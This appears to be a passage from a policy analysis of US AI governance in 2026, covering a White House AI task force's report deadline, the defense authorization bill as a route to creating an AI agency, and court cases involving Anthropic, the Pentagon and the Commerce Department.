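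The report is due on February 1 if its 120 days began with Trump's announcement on October 4. But Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, wrote that they began when the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which would make the report due on February 12. A separate report from the President's science advisers will cover three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". The last could bring alignment into the government's plans, although the Force has not said which agency would handle it.

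The defense bill is the quickest way for Congress to change an agency's duties. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. A December 8 text of the bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also contains the annual intelligence bill and legislation on water projects and forests. After an incident, Congress could add a provision creating an AI agency to a similar bill, which would give the Armed Services committees a large say in the agency's design.

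Court rulings could weaken the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, both of which acted against Anthropic this year. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case and rules for the company, the Pentagon would find it harder to punish a developer over contract terms. A ruling against the June export controls could take away Commerce's quickest way to stop a model, though the judge may not issue one now that the controls have ended.
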